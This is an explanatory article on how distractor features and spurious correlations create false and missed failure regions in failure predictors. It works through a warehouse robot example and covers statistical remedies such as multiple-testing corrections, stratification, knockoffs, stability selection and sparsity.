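# Telling safety-relevant features from distractors: spurious correlation and false failure regions

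## Features, distractors and failure regions

A failure predictor is a model that takes a description of a situation and estimates how likely another system is to fail in it. Engineers train these models on records of past successes and failures, and use them to decide where a system may operate, what to test next and what to repair. The records nearly always include properties that don't affect whether the system fails. A predictor that relies on these properties marks harmless situations as dangerous and often misses dangerous ones. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and robotics have all studied this problem, partly under different names.

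### A robot that drops boxes

Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse and sometimes drops one. It drops them because its wheels slip on wet floors, but the operators do not know that yet. For each trip, their log records whether the box fell, along with the state of the floor, the colour of the box, the colour of the nearest wall, the time of day and dozens of other properties.

The *outcome* is the thing to predict, in this case whether the box fell. A *feature* is any measurable property of a situation that a learner can use to predict the outcome. Some features are columns in a log, and a neural network computes others from raw data such as camera images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds by defining a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. How furry an image looks is a feature in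 this sense, and so is the activation of a unit inside a network.

A *distractor* is a feature that does not affect the outcome. Box colour is one, because the robot would drop just as many boxes if the operators repainted them all. A distractor can still correlate with the outcome. Suppose the loading bay has blue walls and a door that lets in rain, which makes the robot drop boxes. Drops then cluster near blue walls. The loading bay is a *confounder*, a third factor that makes the distractor and the outcome occur together. The link between blue walls and drops is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the data but not because one causes the other. Chance can also produce this pattern, since a few of dozens of columns will happen to match a modest number of drops. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the same two origins, coincidence and an outside variable.

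Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely than statisticians do. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that framed spuriousness in causal terms. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data. This is a different property, because a correlation can hold in new data even when neither variable causes the other. For example, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide quite well, and nobody can change the moon's phase. The blue wall correlation is more fragile because someone could easily repaint the wall.

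A *failure region* is a set of situations, describable by some rule, in which a system fails clearly more often than usual. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, give the example of "rainy weather and low light" for a traffic light detector. They compare the error rate among cases that fit a rule with the base error rate, which is the error rate over all cases. A rule counts as describing a failure region if its error rate exceeds the base rate by a chosen margin and it covers more than a chosen share of all errors. The second condition excludes rules that fit only a few chance errors.

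In the warehouse, "wet floor" is a real failure region, but "near a blue wall" is a *false failure region*. It may well pass the numerical test, because trips past blue walls did end in more drops. But the wall colour doesn't cause the drops, and on a dry day the blue-walled loading bay is as safe as anywhere else. A pipe also leaks in an aisle with grey walls. A predictor that relies on wall colour treats that aisle as safe, so the aisle is a *missed failure region*.

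The problem gets worse when the robot moves to a new environment. An *environment* is one source of data, such as a single warehouse, hospital or city, within which conditions stay roughly constant. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured one in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from the cameras that had supplied its training data, and 41% in pictures from other cameras in the same region, where the mix of species was similar. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The scenery evidently caused part of the difficulty, but the large gap that remained after most of it was removed means that something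 else had changed too.

### Why ordinary training uses whatever predicts

Most models learn by *empirical risk minimisation*. The training algorithm adjusts the model $f$ to make its average error over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ describes a situation, $y_i$ is the true outcome, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction was. The sum does not depend on why a feature predicts the outcome.

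Ilyas and colleagues make this exact for a simple case with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They rescale each feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one, and define its usefulness as the average of $y \cdot f(x)$, which is positive when the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. Training draws on any useful feature, whatever its other properties. In one experiment, they altered training pictures by amounts too small to see, so that an ordinary classifier would assign each one to a different class. They then labelled each picture with that class and trained a new model on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new model did well on unaltered test pictures. The invisible patterns must therefore have been real predictors of the class, so a feature that looks strange to people is not necessarily a distractor.

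Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give a standard example of the harm in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Suppose 95% of the photos of each animal show its usual background. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" then has an average error of only 5%, but it gets every cow on a sandy beach wrong. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. Much newer systems fail in the same way. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, a particular formatting cue accompanied the factual questions, which called for a search. When the experimenters later attached the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

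Testing on held-out data does not expose the problem if those data come from the same pool as the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it is common to shuffle all examples together before splitting them into training and test sets. An engineer who does this with the warehouse log gets a test set in which the blue walls are in the same places as in the training set. Shuffling also discards the record of which trip came from which building, which could have shown that the correlation varies between buildings.

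### Relevant, redundant and irrelevant features

Feature selection, an older branch of machine learning, asks which columns a learner should keep. Its standard definitions come from John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. Write $X_i$ for a feature, $S_i$ for all the other features together, and $Y$ for the outcome. The feature is *strongly relevant* if, for some values that can actually occur,

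$$p(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i,\, S_i=s_i) \neq p(Y=y \mid S_i=s_i)$$

In words, knowing the feature changes the odds of the outcome even when everything else in the log is known. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it fails that test but passes it once some of the other features are removed. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is *irrelevant* and can never help predict the outcome.

Weak relevance covers redundant features. Suppose the robot has two moisture sensors that always agree. Removing either one loses no information, so neither is strongly relevant, but removing both would be disastrous. Turney gets the same result in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* by copying a column. John and colleagues give a slightly harder case with five yes-or-no features. The outcome is "yes" when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is "yes"; $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, and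 $X_5$ the opposite of $X_3$. Then $X_1$ is strongly relevant, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. None of the five changes the odds of the outcome on its own, so screening them one at a time for correlation would discard them all.

These definitions concern probabilities in one body of data, not causation. If the log records wetness perfectly, wall colour adds no further information, so it is not strongly relevant. It is still weakly relevant, because on its own it shifts the odds of a drop. If the moisture sensor occasionally misreads, wall colour carries extra information about whether the floor was really wet and becomes strongly relevant, even though it is still a distractor. John and colleagues aim to keep all strongly relevant features, so an engineer who met that goal exactly would keep wall colour.

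Practical learners can also prefer a distractor to the features that determine the outcome. John and colleagues built a dataset in which the outcome is "yes" when two features $A_0$ and $A_1$ both hold, or when $B_0$ and $B_1$ both hold. They added one feature that has no effect on the outcome but matches it 75% of the time. Three well-known programs for growing decision trees all put that feature at the top of the tree, because each real cause looks weaker on its own. If all sixteen combinations of the four causes are equally common, each cause matches the outcome in only eleven of them, or 69%. When the researchers let a search procedure discard features that did not help, the error fell from 18.8% to zero. Preferring the smallest sufficient set of features does not by itself solve the problem. In their medical example, a program that looks for the fewest features that determine every diagnosis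 in the data selects the patient's social security number, which is useless for diagnosing the next patient.

A relevant feature is also not always useful to a given learner, as Kohavi and John (1997) showed in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when $X_1$ and $X_2$ both hold or when $X_3$ holds. All three features are relevant. But a learner that can only join conditions with "and" does best using $X_3$ alone, at 87.5% accuracy, and adding either of the other features to its rule lowers accuracy.

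### Irrelevant to what?

Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image recognition service on photos of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". The background is a distractor for recognising cows, because it doesn't determine what the animal is, but it may be the most informative feature for finding where this service fails.

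A feature is *task-relevant* if it bears on what the right answer or action is, and *failure-relevant* for a particular system if changing it changes how often that system fails. For example, "cows on beaches" is a real failure region for a classifier that relies on background, as some experimental networks do, even though the beach doesn't change whether the animal is a cow. It is a false failure region for a classifier that uses only the animal's shape.

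In the warehouse, too, wall colour is a distractor for drops only as long as the robot does not use it. If the robot is fitted with a new camera that misjudges distances against blue, wall colour becomes failure-relevant, although the right way to carry a box has not changed. Weight, by contrast, can be task-relevant without being failure-relevant. A heavy box needs a firmer grip, but a robot that adjusts its grip correctly drops heavy boxes no more often than light ones.

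Even whether a feature is "task-relevant" depends on how someone describes the task. Bell and Wang found that papers that criticize a correlation as irrelevant usually don't define "relevant". They discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that shows a person posing proudly with a catch. The photograph is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, so the person is irrelevant to the label even though the picture is mostly about them.

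Changing a feature and observing how the system responds can test whether that feature is relevant to failure. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied a version of this test to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They first found ten surface patterns that correlate with the answers in the training data, such as a negation in the second sentence. Then they edited each pattern out of example sentences while preserving the meaning. The edits changed BERT's predictions for nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's for six. One pattern that correlated very strongly with the answers (an odds ratio of about 10) affected neither model. An edit cannot hold everything else in a sentence fixed, and the procedure often removed several patterns together, so the measured effects are upper limits. Still, both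 models had learned from the same data, and a list of that data's spurious correlations would not have shown which ones either model used.

### What the errors cost

A false failure region wastes work, because the robot refuses jobs near blue walls even in dry weather and testers spend hours driving it past them. It can also lead to the wrong repair. Singla and colleagues expect engineers to draw repairs directly from the regions they find, so that a classifier that fails on monasteries in unusual settings would be trained on pictures with more varied backgrounds. That is sensible if the background causes the failures, but otherwise the repair wastes money, as repainting the loading bay to fix the robot would.

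There is a little evidence on what such misdirected repairs do. Ravuru and Srivastava tried their procedure on film reviews, where their test found no pattern that the model exploited wrongly. When they retrained the model against the tested patterns anyway, accuracy on similar reviews stayed at about 92%. In a second test, on toxic comments, they included one pattern that BERT did not use on its own alongside nine that it did. Worst-group accuracy was about one point lower, which is less than the variation between training runs. On these results, a misdirected repair seems mostly to waste effort, and it leaves the real fault in place.

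A missed failure region leads to accidents, and high average accuracy can hide it for a long time. Singla and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has high overall accuracy but fails to detect pedestrians in particular situations. In the warehouse, the missed region is the grey aisle with the leaking pipe. The operators can't make that aisle safe just by making the predictor more cautious. As long as the predictor relies on wall colour, lowering its alarm threshold makes the robot refuse more often near blue walls, but the robot still drives into the wet aisle until the threshold is so low that it refuses to drive anywhere.

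## How distractors create false failure regions

A predictor can come to rely on a distractor for several reasons. In a log with few failures, a distractor may coincide with the failures by chance. In a log of any size, it may be confounded with the real cause because the two occur together. And even if no distractor correlates with anything, a learner that treats every combination of properties as a separate situation fragments its data and soon has too little on each one. Chance, confounding and fragmentation need different remedies.

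### Chance

Suppose the robot has dropped eight boxes so far. One column of the log records whether each trip took place before or after noon. Half the trips fall on each side, and the time of day makes no difference to the robot. The probability that all eight drops fall on the same side of noon is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8}=\tfrac{1}{128}\approx 0.8\%$$

An engineer who had looked at this column alone could fairly take such a match seriously. But the log has many columns. If it contains 100 distractors like this one, all independent of each other, the probability that at least one of them matches all eight drops is

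$$1-\left(\tfrac{127}{128}\right)^{100}\approx 54\%$$

The engineer is therefore more likely than not to find a distractor that explains all eight drops by chance. A search that accepts seven out of eight will almost certainly find a false failure region, because each distractor has a 7% chance of putting at least seven of the drops on one side.

This chance does not depend on the number of trips. A log of 100,000 trips with eight drops also gives 54%, so a long record of a reliable system offers less protection than it seems to. Each additional drop halves the chance that a given distractor matches them all, so one more drop makes up for doubling the number of distractors. With 16 drops, the chance that any of the 100 distractors matches them all is only about 0.3%.

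Regression models have the same weakness. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) describes David Freedman's 1983 demonstration that when a dataset has about as many variables as data points, standard methods often select unrelated variables as highly significant.

### Corrected tests and fresh data

Statisticians measure this kind of luck with a *p-value*, the probability that an unrelated column would match the outcome at least as well as the observed one does. For a column that matches all eight drops, the p-value is 1/128, or about 0.008. Researchers often accept a finding if its p-value is below 0.05. That allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. For independent tests, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts that chance at over 64% with 20 tests and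 over 99% with 100.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also hides many real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient target. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. To keep it below a chosen level $q$, they sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and look for the highest rank $i$ at which

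$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

They then accept the finding at that rank and every finding with a smaller p-value. Their example is a trial with 15 comparisons between two heart attack treatments. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and three p-values fall below it. The fourth smallest, 0.0095, is for the comparison of death rates. It is above Bonferroni's threshold but below theirs, which is 0.013 at rank four.

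Suppose that half of all trips in the warehouse cross wet floors and that every drop happened on one of them. After eight drops, the wet floor has the same p-value as a distractor that matched by luck. With 101 columns, a column that stands alone needs a p-value below 0.05/101, about 0.0005, so the procedure reports neither. The engineer avoids a false failure region but misses the real one. After 12 drops, all on wet floors, the p-value falls to 1/2,048, which is just low enough for the procedure to report the wet floor.

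Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but the columns of a log are seldom independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows for any dependence, and *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) notes that CleanML, a study of data cleaning, adopted it for this reason. With 101 columns, this version's thresholds are about five times stricter, which raises the number of drops needed from 12 to 15. Many researchers use the original version anyway. According to *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), the original usually keeps the average share of false findings below the target even when tests are dependent. But the share in a single analysis can be far from the average. The procedure often finds nothing, and when it does find something, a much larger share of the findings may be false.

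A simpler check is to wait for eight more drops. A distractor that matched the first eight by luck has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching the new ones on the same side, while the wet floor will match them again. The chance that some distractor passes both rounds is about 0.3%, the same as when analysing all 16 drops at once. But with new drops, the engineer doesn't need to know how many patterns the search covered, which is hard to count when people have also looked through the log informally.

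Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried both remedies on the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose candidate patterns on one set of questions and checked them on another. In a task they designed, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others, and this pattern passed every check. They also examined 34 candidate properties of 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents. On the first set of these questions, 20 of the properties were associated with a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points, but only one of the 20 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Questions with that one property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest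 in the first set, but only 5 points lower in the second.

The model's errors on LongBench may still have followed a pattern. Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in each. When the pattern changed the error rate by ten points, their procedure confirmed it in less than 4% of the simulations. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a pattern had to change the error rate by about 36 points in the smaller searches and 46 in the LongBench search. With samples of this size, a procedure that avoids false failure regions will also miss most real ones where the error rate differs only moderately.

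### Confounding

In a longer example log, the robot made 1,000 trips. The floor was wet on 200 of them, and the robot dropped the box on 30% of those. It dropped the box on 2.5% of the 800 dry trips, for various other reasons. Red boxes mostly arrive through the loading bay, where the rain gets in, so the robot carried red boxes on 160 of the wet trips but only 80 of the dry ones.

| | Wet floor | Dry floor | All trips |
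|---|---|---|---|
| Red boxes | 48 of 160 dropped (30%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 50 of 240 (21%) |
| Other boxes | 12 of 40 dropped (30%) | 18 of 720 (2.5%) | 30 of 760 (4%) |
| All boxes | 60 of 200 dropped (30%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Overall, the robot drops red boxes about five times as often as other boxes, but on each kind of floor it drops them at the same rate as other boxes. "Red box" would still pass the numerical test for a failure region that Singla and colleagues use, because its failure rate is far above the base rate of 8% and it covers 50 of the 80 failures.

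An operator who acts on the pattern and refuses all red boxes stops 240 trips. Of these, 80 were on dry floors and were as safe as any other dry trip. The robot still makes 40 trips over wet floors with boxes of other colours and drops 12 of them. Refusing wet floors instead would stop fewer trips (200) and leave fewer drops (20 rather than 30). But the colour rule still prevents more than half the drops, so an operator who sees accidents fall by that much has little reason to doubt it.

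Corrections for multiple testing don't help here, because the pattern is not a fluke. The gap between red and other boxes is about eight times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference in a log like this), so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for billions of columns. More data of the same kind would make the engineer even more certain of something false, since with 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the gap would be 27 times its standard error. The pattern will also appear in fresh data as long as red boxes keep arriving through the same door.

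Checking that failures become more frequent as a situation better fits the description of a failure region doesn't rule out distractors. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding groups of errors in vision systems, keeps a candidate group only if it passes a check of this kind. The check removes groups that come from careless sorting. But if wet floors cause drops and the floor gets wetter towards the loading bay door, drops will also become more frequent towards the bay's blue walls, so wall colour will pass the check.

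### Comparing like with like

The standard remedy, already shown in the table, is to compare red boxes with other boxes separately on wet floors and on dry ones. Statisticians call this *stratification*, and each group of similar trips is a stratum. It requires counts of successful trips as well as failures, so an engineer can't do it from a list of errors alone.

Stratification works well if the confounder takes only a few values and the log records it correctly. A moisture sensor that is wrong on 10% of trips is enough to bias the comparison. Among trips the sensor marks as wet, the robot would drop about 29% of red boxes and 12% of the others. The robot makes so many dry trips with the other boxes that many of their trips marked wet were actually dry, so colour still appears to raise the risk of a drop after stratification.

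Small strata are another difficulty. Only 40 trips over wet floors involved boxes of other colours. The observed drop rate for these trips would often be off by seven percentage points by chance, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of colour or suggest one that does not exist.

A confounder that varies continuously, such as water depth, causes a deeper problem because no two trips have exactly the same value. The engineer has to group similar depths, and depth still varies within each group. Suppose the robot drops 20% of boxes on a thin film of water and 40% in puddles, and the log calls both "wet". If red boxes cross puddles on three quarters of their wet trips and other boxes on one quarter, the drop rate on "wet" floors will be 35% for red boxes and 25% for the others.

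Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on tests of whether two things are unrelated once a continuous third factor is known. If such a test's false alarm rate stays below 5% for every possible way the data could arise, its chance of detecting any real relation is also at most 5%, however large the sample. The theorem does not apply when the third factor has only two values, because an ordinary test within each group is then enough.

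A useful test for continuous confounders must therefore assume something about the data. Shah and Peters suggest predicting the colour and the drop separately from the water depth, then checking whether the errors of the two predictions still correlate. This works if both predictions become accurate fast enough as data accumulate. The engineer still has to choose a good prediction method, but this is a more familiar problem than modelling everything in the log at once.

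### Knockoffs

In a log with dozens of columns, any column could confound any other, and the engineer can't stratify by all of them. Testing each column on its own doesn't solve this because, as Candès and colleagues point out, such tests will select many features that don't influence the outcome but correlate with one that does. The engineer needs to know whether a column helps predict the outcome once all the other columns are known.

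An engineer can compare each column with a fake version of itself, but the result depends on how the fake is made. If the engineer shuffles the colours at random across all 1,000 trips, about 19 of the 80 drops will involve a "red" box. The real number is 50, so colour looks important. If the engineer shuffles colours only among trips on the same kind of floor, "red" boxes will account for about 48 of the wet drops and 2 of the dry ones, or 50 in total, as in the real log. This second kind of fake keeps the connection between colour and floor, so it shows that colour adds nothing. Repantis and colleagues used the first kind, and they state that passing their checks does not establish a cause.

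Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, use a four-step procedure to build the better kind of fake for all columns at once.

1. For each column, construct a *knockoff*, an artificial column that imitates it, without looking at the outcomes. The knockoffs correlate with each other exactly as the real columns do. The knockoff of "red" also correlates with "wet floor" exactly as "red" itself does. But each knockoff should resemble its own original as little as these conditions allow.
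2. Fit a single model to the real columns and the knockoffs together. Barber and Candès use the *Lasso*, a form of linear regression with a penalty that keeps weak features out of the model. They start with a penalty so high that no feature enters, lower it gradually, and note the penalty at which each column first comes in.
3. Give each real column $j$ a score $W_j$. Its size is the penalty at which the first of the pair entered, so it is large if either came in early. The score is positive if the real column entered before its knockoff and negative if the knockoff came first.
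4. Select all columns with scores of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

The last step works because an irrelevant column and its knockoff are interchangeable. Either is equally likely to enter first, so the score is equally likely to be positive or negative. Irrelevant columns should therefore produce about as many scores above $t$ as below $-t$. The engineer can't tell which high scores belong to irrelevant columns, but can estimate how many do by counting the scores below $-t$. If 20 columns score above $t$ and one scores below $-t$, the formula gives (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. Barber and Candès proved that the expected share of irrelevant columns among those selected is then at most $q$, regardless of the number of columns or the strength of their effects.

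Their proof assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise, and that the log has more trips than columns. The first assumption fails in the warehouse, because a box is either dropped or not. Candès and colleagues removed both conditions in a second version, called model-X knockoffs. It allows any relation between the features and the outcome, but the engineer must know how the features are distributed, including how they vary together. This is often easier to learn than the relation to the outcome, because the engineer can use every trip, including those with no recorded outcome. On genetic data from a study of Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

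For a robot with a single fault, the 1 in the numerator is the more serious limitation. With $q$ at 10%, the fraction can't be small enough unless at least ten columns pass. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) explains that the method must therefore select at least ten features or none, even if the evidence for some of them is overwhelming. If the wet floor is the only cause of drops, the method will nearly always select nothing. The paper's refinement of the method removes part of this problem. Candès and colleagues also describe a test for one column at a time, which works like the shuffling within floor types. It redraws the column many times, given all the others, and counts how often the redrawn version matches the outcome as well as the real one does. This test has no minimum number of selections, but an engineer who runs it on every column has to correct for multiple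 tests again.

Both versions search for what John and colleagues called strongly relevant features, so neither is suited to finding a cause that the log records twice, such as moisture measured by two sensors that always give the same reading.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

Suppose the log doesn't record the state of the floor. Knowing that a box is red then helps predict drops, even when everything else in the log is known. Knockoffs, stratification and every other conditional test can report colour as relevant, and this is correct by their definition of relevance. But an engineer who concludes that the colour causes drops will refuse red boxes.

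In *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021) describe two cases in which a conditional test identifies causes. In the first, the data include every variable that affects the outcome, which they say is often unrealistic. In the second, the missing causes are unrelated to the feature under test once the other recorded features are known. Randomised experiments meet this second condition, but there is usually no reason to expect that ordinary logs do. In genetics, a harmless marker can appear to cause a disease because people inherit it together with a nearby, unrecorded variant that does. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for associations that hold in several different populations.

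An engineer with only one log can still work out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the whole pattern. VanderWeele and Ding's *Sensitivity analysis in observational research* introduced the *E-value*, the smallest ratio by which the confounder would have to be associated with both the feature and the outcome. If the outcome is $R$ times as frequent with the feature as without it, the E-value is $R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$. Red boxes fall 5.3 times as often as others, so their E-value is about 10.

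An unknown factor that strong would often be implausible in medicine, but in the warehouse it is an ordinary wet floor, which makes drops 12 times as frequent and is nearly 13 times as common on trips with red boxes. Machines can have faults that greatly raise the failure rate in particular conditions, so a high E-value is probably less reassuring for a robot than for a drug. The E-value gives only how strong the missing factor would have to be, and the engineer has to judge from knowledge of the building whether such a factor exists.

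The operators could settle the matter more directly with an intervention, repacking the goods and tossing a coin to choose the colour of each box. Red and other boxes would then cross wet floors equally often, and the robot would drop about 8% of each, even if nobody recorded the floor's condition. With 500 trips for each colour, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three or four points, so it would be clear that the 17-point gap in the old log had disappeared.

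Experiments have limits too. The operators can repaint boxes, but they can't randomize the weather. Repainting must also change nothing but the colour, and red paint may be more slippery than brown cardboard. Finally, the operators have to let some failures happen, which is acceptable for boxes but not for pedestrians.

### Fragmentation

Even distractors that match nothing can cause false failure regions. Suppose the engineer describes each trip by ten two-valued distractors, such as morning or afternoon and red or not red. Together they make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations, or cells. If each of 1,000 trips is equally likely to fall into any cell, the expected share of cells with no trips at all is

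$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000}\approx 38\%$$

A cautious learner marks a situation as unsafe until it has seen the robot succeed there. It therefore marks all of the about 385 empty cells as failure regions. The robot then refuses roughly 38% of its next trips, although none of the ten properties affects the robot.

The other cells are hardly more informative. About 377 of them contain exactly one trip. If the robot drops 8% of its boxes, about 30 of these cells will show a failure rate of 100%, and the rest will show zero. A less cautious learner that uses these rates as they are will mark about 30 false failure regions. It will also treat the rest as safe, including cells where the robot happened to cross a dry floor but will cross a wet one next time.

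Collecting more data of the same kind reduces fragmentation, but not confounding. With 5,000 trips, fewer than 1% of the cells would be empty. But each additional distractor doubles both the number of cells and the number of trips needed for the same coverage. Twenty distractors produce over a million cells, and 1,000 trips leave at least 99.9% of them empty. Candès and colleagues make a similar point about relevant features. Even if researchers know exactly which 20 variables determine an outcome, they can't estimate the full relation without either an "astronomically large" sample or a very restrictive model.

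Most learners make a simplifying assumption instead of keeping a table of cells. For example, if a learner assumes that each of the ten properties raises or lowers the risk by its own fixed amount, it needs to estimate only 11 numbers instead of 1,024 and can make predictions for cells it has never seen. This assumption fails when the risk depends on a combination of properties, as in John and colleagues' example, where the outcome is "yes" if exactly one of two features is "yes".

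The other way to avoid false failure regions is to discard distractors before dividing up the trips. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) developed a method for logs with far more columns than records. They draw a random half of the records, run an ordinary selection method such as the Lasso on it, and note which features it picks. They repeat this about 100 times and keep the features picked in at least a set share of the halves, usually between 60% and 90%. A distractor that matches the outcome by chance in one half often doesn't in another.

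Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant features that survive, $E(V)$, has a limit:

$$E(V)\le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{s^{2}}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of columns, $s$ is the average number selected from each half, and $\pi$ is the share of halves in which a feature must appear. With 100 columns, five selections per half and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 0.31, so three such analyses would together leave, on average, fewer than one distractor to split the cells further. A later variant in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) divides the records into two complementary halves each time, and the same limit holds no matter how few times the analyst divides them.

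Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes in each. They scrambled the data for all but six genes, so any link between the other 4,082 and the vitamin was due to chance. The Lasso, tuned the usual way for the best predictions on held-out samples, kept 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out. In a version that also varies the Lasso's penalties at random, all six ranked above every scrambled gene. This is good evidence that stability selection resists chance correlations. The experiment doesn't test confounding, because the scrambling also removed any correlation between the 4,082 genes and the six real ones.

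The limit on false selections assumes that all irrelevant features behave alike. In practice, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), every noise variable must have the same chance of selection. Box colour breaks this assumption because it correlates with the wet floor and most distractors do not. If nobody recorded whether the floor was wet, colour will predict drops in almost every half of the log, and stability selection will keep it. The method can also miss a real cause. If the Lasso picks one of two identical moisture sensors at random, each appears in only about half the selections and both fall below the threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of such a group appears, but the analyst has to know which features belong together.

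Operators who can run experiments can avoid having to fill all the cells by setting all ten properties by coin toss on every trip. Each of the 1,000 trips then counts towards the test of every property. Each test compares about 500 trips with 500 others, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can correct for the ten tests. Operators can still overlook a failure that needs several properties at once, because any particular combination of five occurs on only about 31 trips, and at a drop rate of 8% the robot would drop two or three boxes on those trips anyway.

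## What sparsity guarantees when conditions change

Several rules can fit every trip in one warehouse's log yet give different predictions for the next building. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946, and his best-known example uses an invented colour. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed on or after that date will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that anyone who learns from experience has to distinguish properties that carry over to new cases from properties that don't.

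*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a similar puzzle. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training picture. The correct rule fits all of these pictures, but so does a rule that gives the correct answer when that pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise (in logical notation, "cat XOR pixel colour"). This second rule is wrong on every new picture where the pixel is not red.

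Their solution is to prefer *sparse* rules, which use few features. "Green" is sparser than "grue" because it depends only on an object's colour, while "grue" also depends on the date. They also proved a theorem about when a sparse rule that fits the training data will work in a new environment.

### The price of a large pool

A rule is *k-sparse* if its answer depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ features in the pool. The rule "the box falls if the floor is wet and the box is heavy" is 2-sparse, however many features the pool contains.

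Suppose the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and determines every outcome without exception. An engineer draws $m$ training examples at random and finds a $k$-sparse rule $h$ that matches them all. Aaronson and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ if

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

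Here $C$ is an unspecified constant. The guarantee holds in the training environment and in any new environment where the features that $f$ or $h$ uses occur in the same combinations and just as often as in training. All other features may change in any way.

$\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)$ is the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*. It measures how flexible a set of rules is, in this case the rules available once the engineer has chosen which $k$ features to use. It is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules might all have the form "the box falls if the water is deeper than $t$". For any single trip, some value of $t$ predicts a fall and another predicts no fall. For two trips, no value of $t$ predicts a fall in the shallower water but not in the deeper, so the VC dimension is one. Aaronson's earlier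 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares a small VC dimension to the simplicity that Occam's razor recommends. If the VC dimension is infinite, in some cases no finite number of examples is enough.

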